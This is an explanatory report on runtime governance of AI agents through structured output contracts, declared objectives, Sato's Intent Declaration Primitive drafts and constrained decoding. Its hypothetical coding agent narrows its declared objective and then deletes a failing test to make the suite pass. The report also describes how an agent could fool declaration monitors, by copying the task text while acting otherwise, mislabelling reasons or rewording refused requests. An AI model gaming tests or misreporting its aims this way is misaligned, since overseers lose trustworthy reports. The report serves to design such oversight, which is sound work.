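# Structured Output Contracts and Declared Objectives in the Runtime Governance of AI Agents

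## The agent, the harness and the contract between them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by choosing and calling tools, which are programs that read files, run commands, query databases or send messages. The model only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, supplies its context, runs the tool calls it requests and decides whether the run continues. Developers can therefore use the harness to govern the agent while it works. One way to do this is a structured output contract, which requires the agent to state at every step, in a fixed machine-readable form, what it is trying to do, how far it has got and how sure it is. The contract also specifies what the harness does when a statement is missing, malformed or inconsistent with the task or the agent's actions.

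Checks during the run matter because nobody can fully examine an agent's behaviour in advance. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) attribute this to the language model choosing which actions to take, how many and in what order during the task. Two runs of the same agent on the same task may therefore differ, so there is no single behaviour to inspect at design time.

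### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's agent for software work. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, for instance a shell command that lists the files in a folder. In the case of a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. One pass through the cycle is a step. (Bolin's own word "turn" covers everything from the user's request to the final message, which may take hundreds of tool calls.)

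The model works only from what the harness sends. Each prompt contains the previous one plus the latest results, so prompts get longer during a run, but every model can process only so much text at once. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far. After that, the model receives instructions from the start of the run only in whatever form the list preserves.

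Tool calls in this loop already have a machine-readable form. The definition of Codex's shell tool has a required field for the command and optional fields for the working directory and time limit. Codex also gives the model a tool for updating its plan, with a required plan field and an optional explanation field. That comes close to a statement of objective and progress, but the run continues as long as the model requests tools, whether or not it ever updates the plan.

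ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* lists deciding when the loop is done as one of the harness's duties. In the loop Bolin describes, the harness ends the turn when it receives a message without a tool call. His example of such a message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". This is a completion claim, a statement by the agent that the task or part of it is done. The basic loop returns control to the user without testing the claim.

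### Where a check can sit

Kaptein and colleagues place their check between the model's request for a tool call and its execution, before the call has had any effect outside the model. In their framework, a policy is a deterministic function that takes the agent's identity, the steps so far, the proposed next action and the state of the organisation, and returns a probability that the action violates a rule. The function includes the steps so far because many violations depend on the sequence of actions. For example, reading a customer database and sending an ordinary email to someone outside the company are each harmless alone, but the email may leak data if it follows the read. The framework is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments.

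Before an action, the harness can check the command but has to predict its effects. A command that runs a script, for example, may delete a file that the command doesn't name. After the action, the harness can compare the files with an earlier copy, read the test output, and restore the copy if something is wrong, but it cannot recall a sent email. At the end of the run, it can examine the finished work as a whole. Some completion conditions can only be checked this way, but by then an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it.

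### A task, a schema and two declarations

Suppose a library's date parser fails one test, and a developer asks a coding agent to correct the parser so that the test passes, without changing the public interface (the functions that other programs call) or deleting tests. The harness stores the goal, the two limits and the completion condition where the agent cannot change them. This stored version is the specification. In a coding task, it must be stored outside the folder where the agent edits files.

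A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields that an output must have and the values that each field may take. A small schema for this agent could require an objective and a progress note, both as text, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The record that the agent produces under the schema, alongside its tool call, is its declaration. At step 1 the agent declares:

```json
{
  "step": 1,
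  "objective": "Correct the date parser so that the failing test passes, without changing the public interface or deleting tests",
  "progress": "Not started; reading the parser and the test",
  "confidence": 0.8
}
```

At step 40 it declares:

```json
{
  "step": 40,
  "objective": "Make the test suite pass",
  "progress": "One test still fails",
  "confidence": 0.9
}
```

Both records satisfy the schema, since both objectives are text. But the step-40 objective omits the two limits and no longer mentions the parser. It also makes passing tests the whole aim, rather than the result of a repair as at step 1. The aim has widened from one test to the entire suite, which could lead the agent into code unrelated to dates. Deleting the failing test would achieve the step-40 objective immediately, even though it would explicitly contradict the step-1 objective.

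An agent that still respects both limits might abbreviate its objective to the same five words, so the shorter wording does not prove that its behaviour has changed. The record is still a reason to look more closely before the next tool call runs. What happens then depends on the output contract, which joins the schema to a rule about consequences. Without such a rule, the harness would only log the declarations. Under a rule for this task, the harness might hold the tool call whenever the declared objective omits a limit, send the specification to the model again and require a new declaration. If the omission recurs, the harness would pause the run and notify the developer.

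Haryanto's *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI* proposes a stricter arrangement for fields such as finance and medicine. A responsible person writes an "Intent", a mandate with a goal, fixed constraints, guidance for doubtful cases, an expiry date and the name of someone who takes over when an action falls outside it. The agent cannot create, change or revoke Intents. At each step it selects one, proposes an action and attaches a structured justification that lists the conditions it relies on, pointers to the evidence and the constraints it claims to satisfy. A separate gate first checks the fixed constraints, such as a requirement that a company's cash last at least six months. The gate then rejects the action, escalates it to the named person or passes it to a further stage, where a different language model compares it with the written guidance. That model can stop an action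 that the fixed constraints allowed, but it cannot release one that they blocked.

The proposal has not been implemented. It differs from the date-parsing example mainly in that the agent chooses its objective from a list that people have written, so it could not choose "make the test suite pass" unless somebody had authorised that objective. The agent could still choose the right objective and propose an action that does not serve it, so Haryanto's gate also examines the action.

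### Four uses of the word "contract"

Writers on agents use "contract" in several senses, and a system can honour one kind of contract while breaking another. The table applies four of these senses to the date-parsing task, assuming that the agent deletes the failing test at step 41.

| What the contract governs | Requirement in the date-parsing task | Result at step 41 |
|---|---|---|
| The form of a message | Every output has an objective, a progress note and a confidence between 0 and 1 | Satisfied |
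| The content of a declaration | The objective names the parser and both limits | Broken since step 40 |
| The permitted actions | No tool call deletes a test or changes the public interface | Broken |
| The conditions of completion | The original date-parsing test still exists and passes | Broken |

The wording of the completion condition matters a good deal. Had the developer written only "all tests pass", the deletion would have satisfied it.

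An output contract directly governs form and content. It covers actions and completion only if its rule also requires the harness to check them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses "contract" differently, for an agent's conduct over a whole session. It distinguishes this from the validation of single responses and from "resource contracts", which limit what an agent may consume.

### Three comparisons

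The specification, the declaration and the action form three pairs, and a mismatch in any pair is a divergence.

The harness can compare the text of the specification with that of the declaration before the action runs. This comparison catches the change at step 40, but it misses an agent that copies the original task into every declaration and then does something else.

In that case, the harness needs to compare the declaration with the action. If an agent declares the step-1 objective but asks to delete a test, the request contradicts the declared objective. But the same request is consistent with the step-40 objective, so a harness that relied on this comparison alone would allow the deletion if the agent declared that objective.

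The harness catches the deletion by comparing the action with the specification, whatever the agent has declared. A declared objective is still useful, partly because an action often does not reveal its purpose. An edit to the parser may repair the handling of dates, or it may recognise the input of that one test and return the expected answer. Neither edit deletes a test or touches the public interface, so a harness that checks only the two limits accepts both. A declared objective, together with a progress note, gives the harness something more specific to compare with the edit. The declaration can also reveal a problem before the agent has broken any limit, as at step 40. Both advantages shrink if the declaration is unfaithful, meaning that it names an objective other than the one that drives the agent's behaviour.

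### Design by contract, runtime verification and the reference monitor

The programming sense of "contract" comes from Bertrand Meyer's method of design by contract. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) explains it with a courier service in Paris. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours but owes nothing if the package is too heavy or the client has not paid. In software, the calling program's obligation is the precondition, and the called routine's obligation is the postcondition. Eiffel Software's tutorial on Meyer's language Eiffel defines a class invariant as a condition that applies to a class as a whole. In the date-parsing task, the precondition is that the test fails at the start, the postcondition is that it passes at the end, and the two limits resemble invariants, which must hold after every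 step. Under Meyer's scheme, a broken precondition reveals a bug in the caller and a broken postcondition a bug in the routine, so if the test already passed at the start, the mistake lies with whoever set the task.

Some of Meyer's assumptions fit agents badly. His conditions are Boolean expressions that a program can evaluate, but deciding whether "make the test suite pass" agrees with the specification requires interpreting what they mean. His contracts may also leave general laws and customs unstated, because both sides know them. The developer in the example relies on such a custom, since the task forbids deleting tests but not editing the expected answer inside one. Meyer also argues that once a contract assigns a condition to one party, the other should not check it again. This works when both parties meet their obligations, but a harness has no guarantee that the agent will.

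*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines runtime verification as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. A monitor reads the run and returns a verdict, either online, while the run is in progress, or offline, from a recording. The monitor needs no model of the system's inner workings, so the approach is suitable for language models.

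Leucker and Schallhart argue that a monitor needs a third verdict, "inconclusive", besides true and false. While every test is still in place, a monitor cannot report the property "the agent never deletes a test" as true, because the next step may violate it. At step 40 of the example, the verdict on both limits is inconclusive. The declaration gives grounds for alarm at that point, although the actions so far do not. Runtime verification in the strict sense covers only detection, so intervening in the run takes additional machinery.

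Computer security supplies a model for that machinery. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel report for the US Air Force, describes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. The panel assumed a malicious user with legitimate access to the machine, which is a much harsher assumption than Meyer's. It required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. The panel faulted a Honeywell operating system on the last requirement because the system and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

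All three requirements apply to a harness that enforces an output contract. To protect against tampering, the harness must prevent the agent from editing the specification or the checking code. Invoking the check every time is difficult because the harness may not restrict every tool. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex; tools from MCP servers, which are separate programs that users connect to the agent, have to enforce their own limits. If the harness guards the test files only against shell commands, a connected file-editing tool can still delete them.

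The size requirement is hardest to meet for checks of meaning. A few lines of code can compare the list of test files before and after a step, and a developer can test that code completely. If a check uses a language model to judge whether two objectives agree, nobody can analyse it to the same standard. Haryanto's design accepts such a model as a judge but does not let it overrule the fixed constraints. If the model wrongly approves an action, those constraints are the only protection left.

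## What the agent declares at each step

The date-parsing agent declares an objective, a progress note and a confidence. Schemas for other agents range from a single sentence of justification to more than twenty fields, and the fields determine which changes in the agent's behaviour a harness can detect. Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, sets out one of the longest schemas, with 22 fields, 11 of them mandatory in the standard form.

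Sato starts from a gap in access control. An agent's credential establishes what the agent may do, but two agents can request the same action on the same record for different purposes, and a system that checks only the credential, the action and the record will treat them alike. The IDP adds a statement of purpose to the request. The enforcing part of the harness, which Sato calls the Governing Enforcement Component, checks the form of this statement, signs it and writes it to an append-only log before it evaluates the request against the organisation's rules, using a policy language called Cedar. The component does not evaluate requests that lack the statement.

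### The mandatory fields of the IDP

Six of the 11 mandatory fields identify the record by giving the declaration's identifier, the session, the governed object (such as a booking or purchase order), the agent's credential, the step number and the time. Ordinary software around the model could fill these in, but the other five fields depend on the model.

| Field | What the agent enters | Permitted values |
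|---|---|---|
| `requested_action` | The action it wants to take | One exact action name, without wildcards |
| `declared_goal` | The goal that it believes the action serves | An identifier and up to 500 characters of text |
| `reasoning_basis` | Its grounds for choosing the action | A type from a list and up to 1,000 characters of text |
| `confidence_level` | Its confidence that the action is appropriate | A number from 0 to 1 |
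| `hem_urgency` | Whether a person should decide | `NONE`, `RECOMMENDED` or `REQUIRED` |

The goal field is about the action and need not describe the whole task. An agent repairing the date parser could declare "find the function that reads month names" at one step and "correct the handling of leap days" at another. Both entries are acceptable, and neither mentions the public interface or the ban on deleting tests. The IDP has no separate field for limits.

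The type in `reasoning_basis` takes one of six values:

- `RULE_BASED`: the agent is following a predetermined rule or procedure.
- `INFERENCE`: the agent has concluded from the context that the action is appropriate.
- `INSTRUCTION`: a person or a higher-ranking agent has told it to act, and the explanation must identify the source.
- `UNCERTAINTY_REDUCTION`: the action gathers information and does not directly advance the goal.
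- `MISSION_STAGE`: the action moves a larger declared mission to its next stage.
- `RETRY_CONTINUATION`: the agent is trying again after a refusal or failure.

Implementers may add their own values to the list. The last type has the most detailed requirements. The agent must cite the earlier attempt and explain what failed, what has changed since and why the new attempt should succeed. If the explanation is vague, the harness logs a warning but may still let the request through.

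To help with retries, Sato requires every refusal to list the fields that, if changed, would have produced permission. An agent that misunderstood a rule can use this list to correct its plan, but an agent can also use it to reword the declaration and request the same action.

`confidence_level` is the agent's own estimate of how likely the current step is to be appropriate, not how likely the task is to succeed. An agent may be 95% confident that running the tests is appropriate and still doubt that it will ever repair the parser. The harness cannot verify the estimate when it arrives.

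`hem_urgency` takes its name from the Human Escalation Mechanism, the part of Sato's scheme that brings in a person. If the agent sets the field to `REQUIRED`, the harness suspends the run even when the rules permit the action. A companion draft, *The Agent Execution Protocol (AEP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), gives the person five options: approve, approve with constraints, redirect the agent, end the run or postpone the decision. An agent that is no longer aware of a limit has no reason to ask for help, so escalation cannot depend on this field alone. Sato's harness can also escalate on its own, for example when a policy rule requires human judgment.

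The step number, `step_sequence`, starts at 1 and must increase with every action, which helps the harness detect repeated declarations. Neither it nor any other field in the IDP records how much of the work is done, so an agent at step 40 may be nearly finished or repeating steps without making progress.

In the companion draft, the harness works out the agent's position itself. Every governed object has a fixed set of states, such as "confirmed" for a booking, and before each step the harness calculates a path from the current state to the target. This is more reliable than asking the agent, but it only works when the states and the paths between them can be defined in advance. Nobody can do that for the repair of a date parser, so a schema for coding agents needs another source of information about progress.

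The optional field `reasoning_mode` has eight possible values, which describe the circumstances in which the agent is acting. Some values restrict other fields. For example, an agent that sets the field to `META`, meaning it is reasoning about its own execution, must also recommend or require a human decision. Ordinary code can enforce such a rule because detecting a contradiction between two fields requires no knowledge of the task.

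### The link to an expected outcome

A declaration at step 40 is easier to judge if the harness can compare it with a commitment that the agent or its operator submitted before the run. In the companion draft, Sato calls this commitment an Expected Outcome Declaration. It specifies a target state, conditions for success, and conditions under which the agent must not claim success. It may also include a Plan B.

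Each success condition has a field, a comparison and a value, so ordinary code can evaluate it. For the date-parsing task, one could be that `date_test_status` equals "passed". A failure condition in the same format could be that `deleted_tests` is greater than 0. The harness would have to get both values from the files and test output, not from the agent.

Before the run starts, the harness performs what the IDP calls an intake endorsement. The request must carry the credential of a person or operator who authorises the outcome. The harness checks that the target state exists for that kind of object and that the outcome lies within the agent's mandate, then signs the result. Later declarations refer to the endorsed outcome by its identifier. The agent cannot revise the commitment during the run; a new version requires a new session. When the session closes, the harness compares the final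 state with the conditions and records whether it matched them fully, partly, through Plan B or not at all.

The endorsed outcome therefore serves much the same purpose as the specification in the date-parsing example, but the agent may have written it. If the agent had submitted "all tests pass" as its success condition, the two limits would have been missing before the first step. The automatic checks test whether the target states are valid and the permission is sufficient, so the person whose credential authorises the outcome would have to notice that the limits were missing.

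The harness can also derive an outcome from a request in ordinary language. If the request exceeds the agent's permissions, Sato forbids the harness to narrow it silently. The harness must either mark the derived outcome as out of scope or attach a warning that a person acknowledges before the run. This rule applies to target states, so it would not catch a derivation that kept the goal of a passing test but left out the ban on deleting tests.

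### Standing and implementation

The IDP is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document submitted by Tom Sato of MyAuberge K.K. to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises Internet protocols. The heading "Standards Track" records the author's intention and does not mean that the IETF has adopted the proposal. MyAuberge is a Japanese company that runs a small hotel and a farm, and travel booking is a recurring example in this family of drafts.

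Version 01 of Sato's draft is dated 17 May 2026, and version 03 followed a week later. This report describes version 05, which is dated 30 June 2026 and expires on 30 December 2026 because Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months. A related draft of 4 September 2026, *The Agent Orchestration Protocol (AOP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), still refers to version 05.

The drafts are not yet consistent, and two developers who followed them faithfully could build harnesses that reject each other's declarations. The IDP's introduction requires the harness to reject declarations in any session without an endorsed outcome, unless the agent is in Class 1, the least restricted of three classes. But its field definitions make the outcome mandatory only for Class 3, and for Class 2 the harness only logs that it is missing. The execution protocol requires the harness to refuse a declaration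 whose target state departs from the endorsed outcome, yet the IDP has no field for a target state. Under the protocol, each declaration should also carry a cryptographic fingerprint of the information the agent received before the step. This would be useful in a dispute about what the agent knew, but version 05 of the IDP has no field for it either.

The only evidence of an implementation comes from the author, Sato. In *Mandate JWT & Cross-Principal Transaction ID (XPID)*, a slide deck on two other drafts in the family, Sato states that a reference implementation already exists, but the slides contain no code or test results. Elsewhere Sato describes the Sovereign Object OS, the system at the center of the drafts, as the reference implementation of the enforcing component. Neither statement includes measurements of how accurately language models complete the IDP's fields or how much overhead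 the declarations add.

### Two smaller schemas

An agent can also make its declaration inside the tool call. One experimental shell tool for coding agents requires three arguments: the command, a type and a free-text reason. The type can be one of seven values. An agent uses `collect-info` to read without changing anything, `change-state` for a lasting change that belongs to the task, `setup` for preparatory changes such as installing a package, `revert` to undo an earlier change and `cleanup` to remove its own temporary files. The other two values are `test-hypothesis`, for experiments, and `verify`, for confirmation. The same command can fall under either, since an agent might run the date test because it doubts its latest edit or because it wants to confirm finished work.

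The harness rejects a command whose type is missing or unknown and returns an error that the model must correct. It also rejects reasons of fewer than 20 characters. For `test-hypothesis`, the reason must state the hypothesis and what result would refute it. The tools for reading and editing files require only a reason, because the choice of tool already shows the kind of action.

Browser Use is a software library for agents that operate a web browser. Its standard output schema includes the model's evaluation of its previous goal, a note of what it needs to remember, its next goal and a list of actions. According to Browser Use's *Output Format*, the library keeps a complete history of each run. It also provides a function that lets developers read the agent's reasoning at each step.

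The field for evaluating the previous goal has no counterpart in the IDP. If the agent tried to open a menu and the page did not change, it can record the failure in this field before it plans the next action. The evaluation is still the agent's own opinion. Browser Use warns that the report of success at the end of a run is also the agent's assessment, and advises developers to confirm important outcomes in the destination system.

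The library also has a "flash" mode, whose schema drops the evaluation and the next goal and keeps only the memory note and the actions. A harness that relied on the dropped fields would lose them when somebody switched to this mode. A Rust program with the same three fields poses a related risk because it reads a missing value as empty text, so an agent can omit its next goal without causing an error.

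### Choices in the design of a schema

With a closed vocabulary, ordinary code can act on the declaration, for example by holding every `change-state` call for approval or raising an alert at the first `revert`. Free text lets the agent state a particular belief or purpose, but a person or another model has to interpret it. This is why the IDP and the shell tool both combine a type with an explanation.

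The shell tool's types are easier to check than the IDP's because they describe what the command does. If an agent declares `collect-info` and the command deletes a file, the harness can refuse it without any information about the task. The IDP's types describe the agent's grounds for acting, so inspecting the command can't show that `INFERENCE` is false. At most, the harness can look up supporting records, such as the instruction the agent cites or the earlier attempt it claims to be retrying.

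A closed vocabulary also gives an agent an incentive to mislabel once the harness attaches consequences to the labels. The IDP makes the declared type available to the organisation's policy rules. If a rule is more lenient for `INSTRUCTION` than for `INFERENCE`, an agent can gain permission by declaring `INSTRUCTION`, unless the harness checks that the instruction exists.

An agent that declares its purpose before acting cannot adjust the explanation to fit the result. But it also doesn't know the result yet, so any account of progress lags one step behind. Browser Use's schema deals with this by having the agent review its previous goal and state its next one in each output.

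The order of fields within a single output also matters, because a language model writes from beginning to end. An objective written before the tool call can influence which call the model chooses, whereas one written afterwards may only justify a call already chosen. JSON attaches no meaning to the order of fields, so developers who want the objective first have to enforce that order when they generate the output.

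A developer must also decide how much one declaration covers. Browser Use allows several actions under a single next goal, which keeps the overhead low when an agent fills in a form, but the declaration then does not show a harness which action served which purpose. In the date-parsing task, if one output edited the parser and also deleted a test, a single objective could describe the edit accurately and leave the deletion unexplained. The IDP and the shell tool require a declaration for every action.

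More declarations mean more tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write text. Suppose a run has *n* steps and each declaration takes *d* tokens. The model writes *nd* tokens of declarations in total. If each prompt contains everything before it, as in the Codex loop, the model also rereads the declaration from step 1 another *n* − 1 times, the one from step 2 another *n* − 2 times, and so on. The rereading adds

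*d* × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

tokens of input. With 100 tokens per declaration and 40 steps, the model writes 4,000 extra tokens and rereads 78,000. The harness can reduce the second figure by removing old declarations from the prompt, but then the agent can no longer see what it declared earlier.

The 4,000 written tokens also delay the run, because the model must finish each declaration before the harness can execute the action. Sato argues that explaining refusals saves computation by preventing pointless retries, but doesn't report how much computation this saves or how much the declarations use.

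The IDP offers a simpler "thin profile" for agents with limited reasoning ability. It makes the declared goal, reasoning basis and confidence optional, so a minimal record contains the requested action and the urgency but not the agent's goal. The draft advises against using this profile for risky actions and allows the rules for a particular kind of object to exclude it.

### Step 40 in two schemas

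Suppose that at step 40 the date-parsing agent has just edited the parser and wants to run the tests again. In the IDP, with shortened identifiers and without most of the fields that software can supply, its declaration might be:

```json
{
  "step_sequence": 40,
  "requested_action": "repo:tests:run",
  "declared_goal": {
    "goal_id": "goal-1",
    "description": "Make the test suite pass"
  },
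  "reasoning_basis": {
    "type": "UNCERTAINTY_REDUCTION",
    "description": "One test still failed; find out whether the last edit fixed it"
  },
  "confidence_level": 0.9,
  "hem_urgency": "NONE",
  "endorsed_eod_id": "outcome-1"
}
```

With the three-argument shell tool, the same agent might send:

```json
{
  "command": "pytest -q",
  "type": "test-hypothesis",
  "reason": "The last edit should fix the remaining test; another failure would refute this"
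}
```

The IDP record makes the lost limits visible. Its goal is shorter than the goal at step 1, and `endorsed_eod_id` points to a signed outcome that should contain the limits. The harness can retrieve that outcome and have a person or a model compare it with the recorded goal. If the agent kept the same goal identifier throughout, even a simple text comparison would show that the description had changed, although it would also flag a harmless rewording.

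The shell record contains a sound reason for a sensible command. Neither this reason nor the earlier ones mention the limits, because the tool requires a reason only for the command. Someone who read all 40 reasons couldn't identify a step at which the limits disappeared.

The IDP's advantage depends on how the agent uses the goal field. If the agent had entered "find out whether the last edit works" as its goal, the declaration would have met the definition but been as uninformative as the shell record. A developer who adopts the IDP for this purpose should therefore instruct the agent to restate the goal of the whole task, or add a field for it.

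The shell tool is more useful at step 41, when the agent tries to delete the failing test. If the agent labels the deletion `change-state`, the harness can hold it for approval. If the agent labels it `cleanup`, the harness can check whether the agent created the file, and a test from the original library fails that check. Under the IDP, stopping the deletion requires a policy rule against it.

A schema can also ask for the limits directly, in a field where the agent lists the identifiers of the limits it is observing:

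```json
"limits": ["public-interface-unchanged", "no-tests-deleted"]
```

Ordinary code can detect a missing identifier, so nobody has to interpret a sentence. But an agent can copy the list and then ignore it, so the field is much better for detecting that an agent has forgotten an item than that it has violated one.

### Declarations as audit records

After the date-parsing run, a plain command log would show an investigator that the agent deleted a test. The declarations would also show that its stated objective had narrowed one step earlier, which suggests that the deletion came from a changed aim rather than an isolated slip. Sato wants this recorded before each action so that nobody has to reconstruct the agent's purpose later. For a permitted action, the log contains the declaration, the change the action produced, the result, and a check that the harness carried out the action named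 in the request.

How far an investigator can trust the log depends on who could have altered it. At the lowest of the IDP's three conformance levels, the enforcing component may be a library inside the agent's own program. The next level moves it to a separate process and keeps the signing key out of the agent's reach, and the highest places it in protected hardware. These measures prevent later changes to a declaration, but, as Sato acknowledges, the agent may have written something false to begin with. The schema also includes an optional field called `audit_accessible`, which the agent can set to false. The draft doesn't specify what happens when it does.

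Sato goes further and claims that the IDP satisfies Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which Sato describes as a duty to keep logs sufficient for later review of a system's decisions. The Article itself requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after it reaches the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. For certain biometric systems, the logs must also record details such as the period of each use and who verified the results.

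That text does not require a record of a system's goal, reasoning or confidence. A provider could meet the duty without declarations of intent, and including them would not ensure compliance if, for instance, the log omitted a relevant event that did not involve a governed action. IDP records could still form part of a compliant log, because they are automatic, timestamped and tied to individual actions. Whether the duty applies to a particular agent depends on the Act's classification of high-risk uses and its staged dates of application. A coding agent that repairs a date parser would not ordinarily be classified as high-risk.

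Other legal references in the drafts also call for caution. The IDP matches its conformance levels to "risk classifications" in Article 9, but that article concerns risk management, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Article 6. Sato's orchestration draft cites Article 22 as a transparency rule for systems that interact with people, but that rule is in Article 50, and Article 22 covers authorised representatives. The Act presumes that a system which follows a harmonised European standard meets the requirements the standard covers, but this presumption does not extend to individual Internet-Drafts.

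## How the required form is enforced

A harness can check a declaration only if the record arrives complete and in a form that ordinary code can read. Developers can ask for that form in the prompt, validate each output and retry when it fails, or use constrained decoding, in which the software that runs the model excludes every token that would break the schema before picking the next one.

### Asking in the prompt

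The simplest method is to put the schema, and perhaps an example record, in the prompt. How well this works varies widely between models. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on grade-school maths problems, with answers requested in JSON. A parser failed on 0.1% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's outputs and 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models and found that only 65% of their JSON outputs were valid when the prompt alone enforced the format.

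Even low failure rates matter when a run has many steps. If each output is valid with probability *v*, independently of the others, then all *n* outputs are valid with probability *vⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 40-step run has about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one invalid output.

### Validating and retrying

The harness can also parse each output and check it against the schema. If the check fails, it sends the model the error and asks again. The experimental shell tool in the previous section handles a missing type this way. If each attempt is valid with probability *v*, independently of the others, the chance that *k* in a row fail is (1 − *v*)*ᵏ*. When *v* is 65%, about 4% of steps would still lack a valid record after three attempts. In practice, the error message may help the model correct its output, but a model that has misunderstood the schema may repeat its mistake.

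A case study on the website of JSON Schema, the most common schema language, calls retry loops expensive, slow and unreliable because nothing guarantees that they ever succeed. The case study promotes constrained decoding, but it is right that retries carry no such guarantee. The harness therefore needs a limit on attempts and a rule for what happens if the last one fails, such as pausing the run.

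Tam and colleagues instead prompted Claude 3 Haiku to reformat the outputs that had failed to parse, and scores in JSON and YAML improved. This is riskier for a declaration than for a maths answer, since the repairing model might reword the objective while fixing the syntax. A harness that repairs records this way should keep the original output.

### Constrained decoding

A language model generates text one token at a time, from a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding changes those probabilities as follows:

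1. The provider's software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted string.
2. Before each token, the software works out from the text so far which tokens could continue a permitted string. Call this set *A*.
3. It sets the scores of all tokens outside *A* to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero. This is the mask.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks the next token from them.

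*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the last two operations formally. If the model gives token *t* the probability *p*(*t*), its probability after masking is

*q*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / *α* for tokens in *A*, and 0 for all others,

where *α* is the total probability that the model gave to the tokens in *A*.

Suppose the date-parsing agent has just edited the parser, and it is unclear whether the edit worked. Its schema permits two values in the status field, `blocked` and `in_progress`, and for simplicity each is a single token. The model assigns them probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05, and the other 0.85 goes to words that express doubt.

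| Next token | Model's probability | Two values allowed | `unknown` also allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `blocked` | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| `in_progress` | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| `unknown` | 0.30 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Other words of doubt | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

With two values, *α* is 0.15, so the probability of `blocked` rises to 0.10 / 0.15 = 0.67 and that of `in_progress` to 0.33. The harness will therefore read that the agent is blocked two times out of three, and the record won't show that the model originally gave `blocked` a probability of only 0.10.

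*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures the size of such changes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a single token, the divergence is ln(1/*α*), which is 0 when the model already gave all its probability to permitted tokens and 1.9 in the two-value example. The divergences add up over the tokens of an output.

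Adding `unknown` to the permitted values fixes most of the problem. This keeps the model's preference for that word and raises *α* to 0.45. The prompt should explain what the value means, so that the model also uses it where it would otherwise have written "unclear" or "not sure". Another fix is to put a free-text field before the status, where the agent can write that it has not rerun the test. The status must still be one of the permitted values, but a person or another model can see the agent's doubt beside it.

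Retrying alone would not preserve the doubt. If the attempts were independent and the harness rejected every status except the two permitted ones, it would need between six and seven attempts on average and would accept the same values in the same proportions, 0.67 and 0.33. But the harness could log the answers it rejected.

### Distortion between permitted values

In the status example, `blocked` was twice as likely as `in_progress` both before and after masking. When values consist of several tokens, masking can also change the relative probabilities of the permitted values. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) shows this with a model that gives equal probability to every string of three binary digits, and a rule that permits only strings with exactly one 1. The permitted strings are 001, 010 and 100, so each should have a probability of 1/3.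 But both 0 and 1 can begin a permitted string, so the mask leaves each first digit at 1/2. Only 100 begins with 1, so it receives 1/2, while 001 and 010 receive 1/4 each. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a similar example with five digits, in which one of 17 permitted strings rises from 1/17 to 1/2.

The same effect can reverse an agent's report. Suppose the model gives 0.10 to `blocked` and 0.40 to the opening token `in`, mostly because it is likely to write "in doubt". After `in`, it gives only 0.10 to `_progress`, so the full value `in_progress` has a probability of 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04, less than half that of `blocked`. But the mask rescales only the next token's probabilities, which raises `in` to 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Once the model has written `in`, the mask permits only `_progress`, so the record will contain `in_progress` four times out of five.

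To avoid this, the software would have to weight each token by the probability that the model goes on to complete a permitted string. Lee and colleagues note that computing this probability exactly is intractable, so the available methods approximate it.

### What the providers guarantee

In their developer guides, OpenAI (*Structured Outputs*) and Anthropic (*Structured outputs*) both promise outputs that match a supplied schema. Anthropic says it uses constrained decoding. The first request with a new schema takes longer because the software must compile the schema into a grammar, which it stores for 24 hours after the last use. OpenAI also offers the older JSON mode, which ensures valid JSON but not the required fields, and advises developers who use it to validate the output and possibly retry.

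Along with masking, Anthropic's software automatically adds a description of the format to the prompt, and OpenAI trains its models to understand complicated schemas. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that GPT-4o with the new feature matched complex schemas in 100% of the company's tests, while an older GPT-4 model scored below 40%. Because the models differ, the comparison does not isolate the effect of masking. A model that knows the format may also give less probability to words of doubt and more to the permitted values before any masking. In that case the loss would not be visible even in a log of token probabilities, so the schema should include a place to express doubt however the developer enforces it.

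The two interfaces support different parts of the JSON Schema language.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Number ranges, such as 0 to 1 | Supported, except for fine-tuned models | Not supported |
| Optional fields | All fields required, but a field may permit `null` | Up to 24 across a request |
| Fixed lists of values | Up to 1,000 values in a schema | Supported, but capitalisation may differ from the schema |
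| Schemas that refer to themselves | Supported | Not supported |
| Order of fields | As in the schema | Required fields first, then optional ones |

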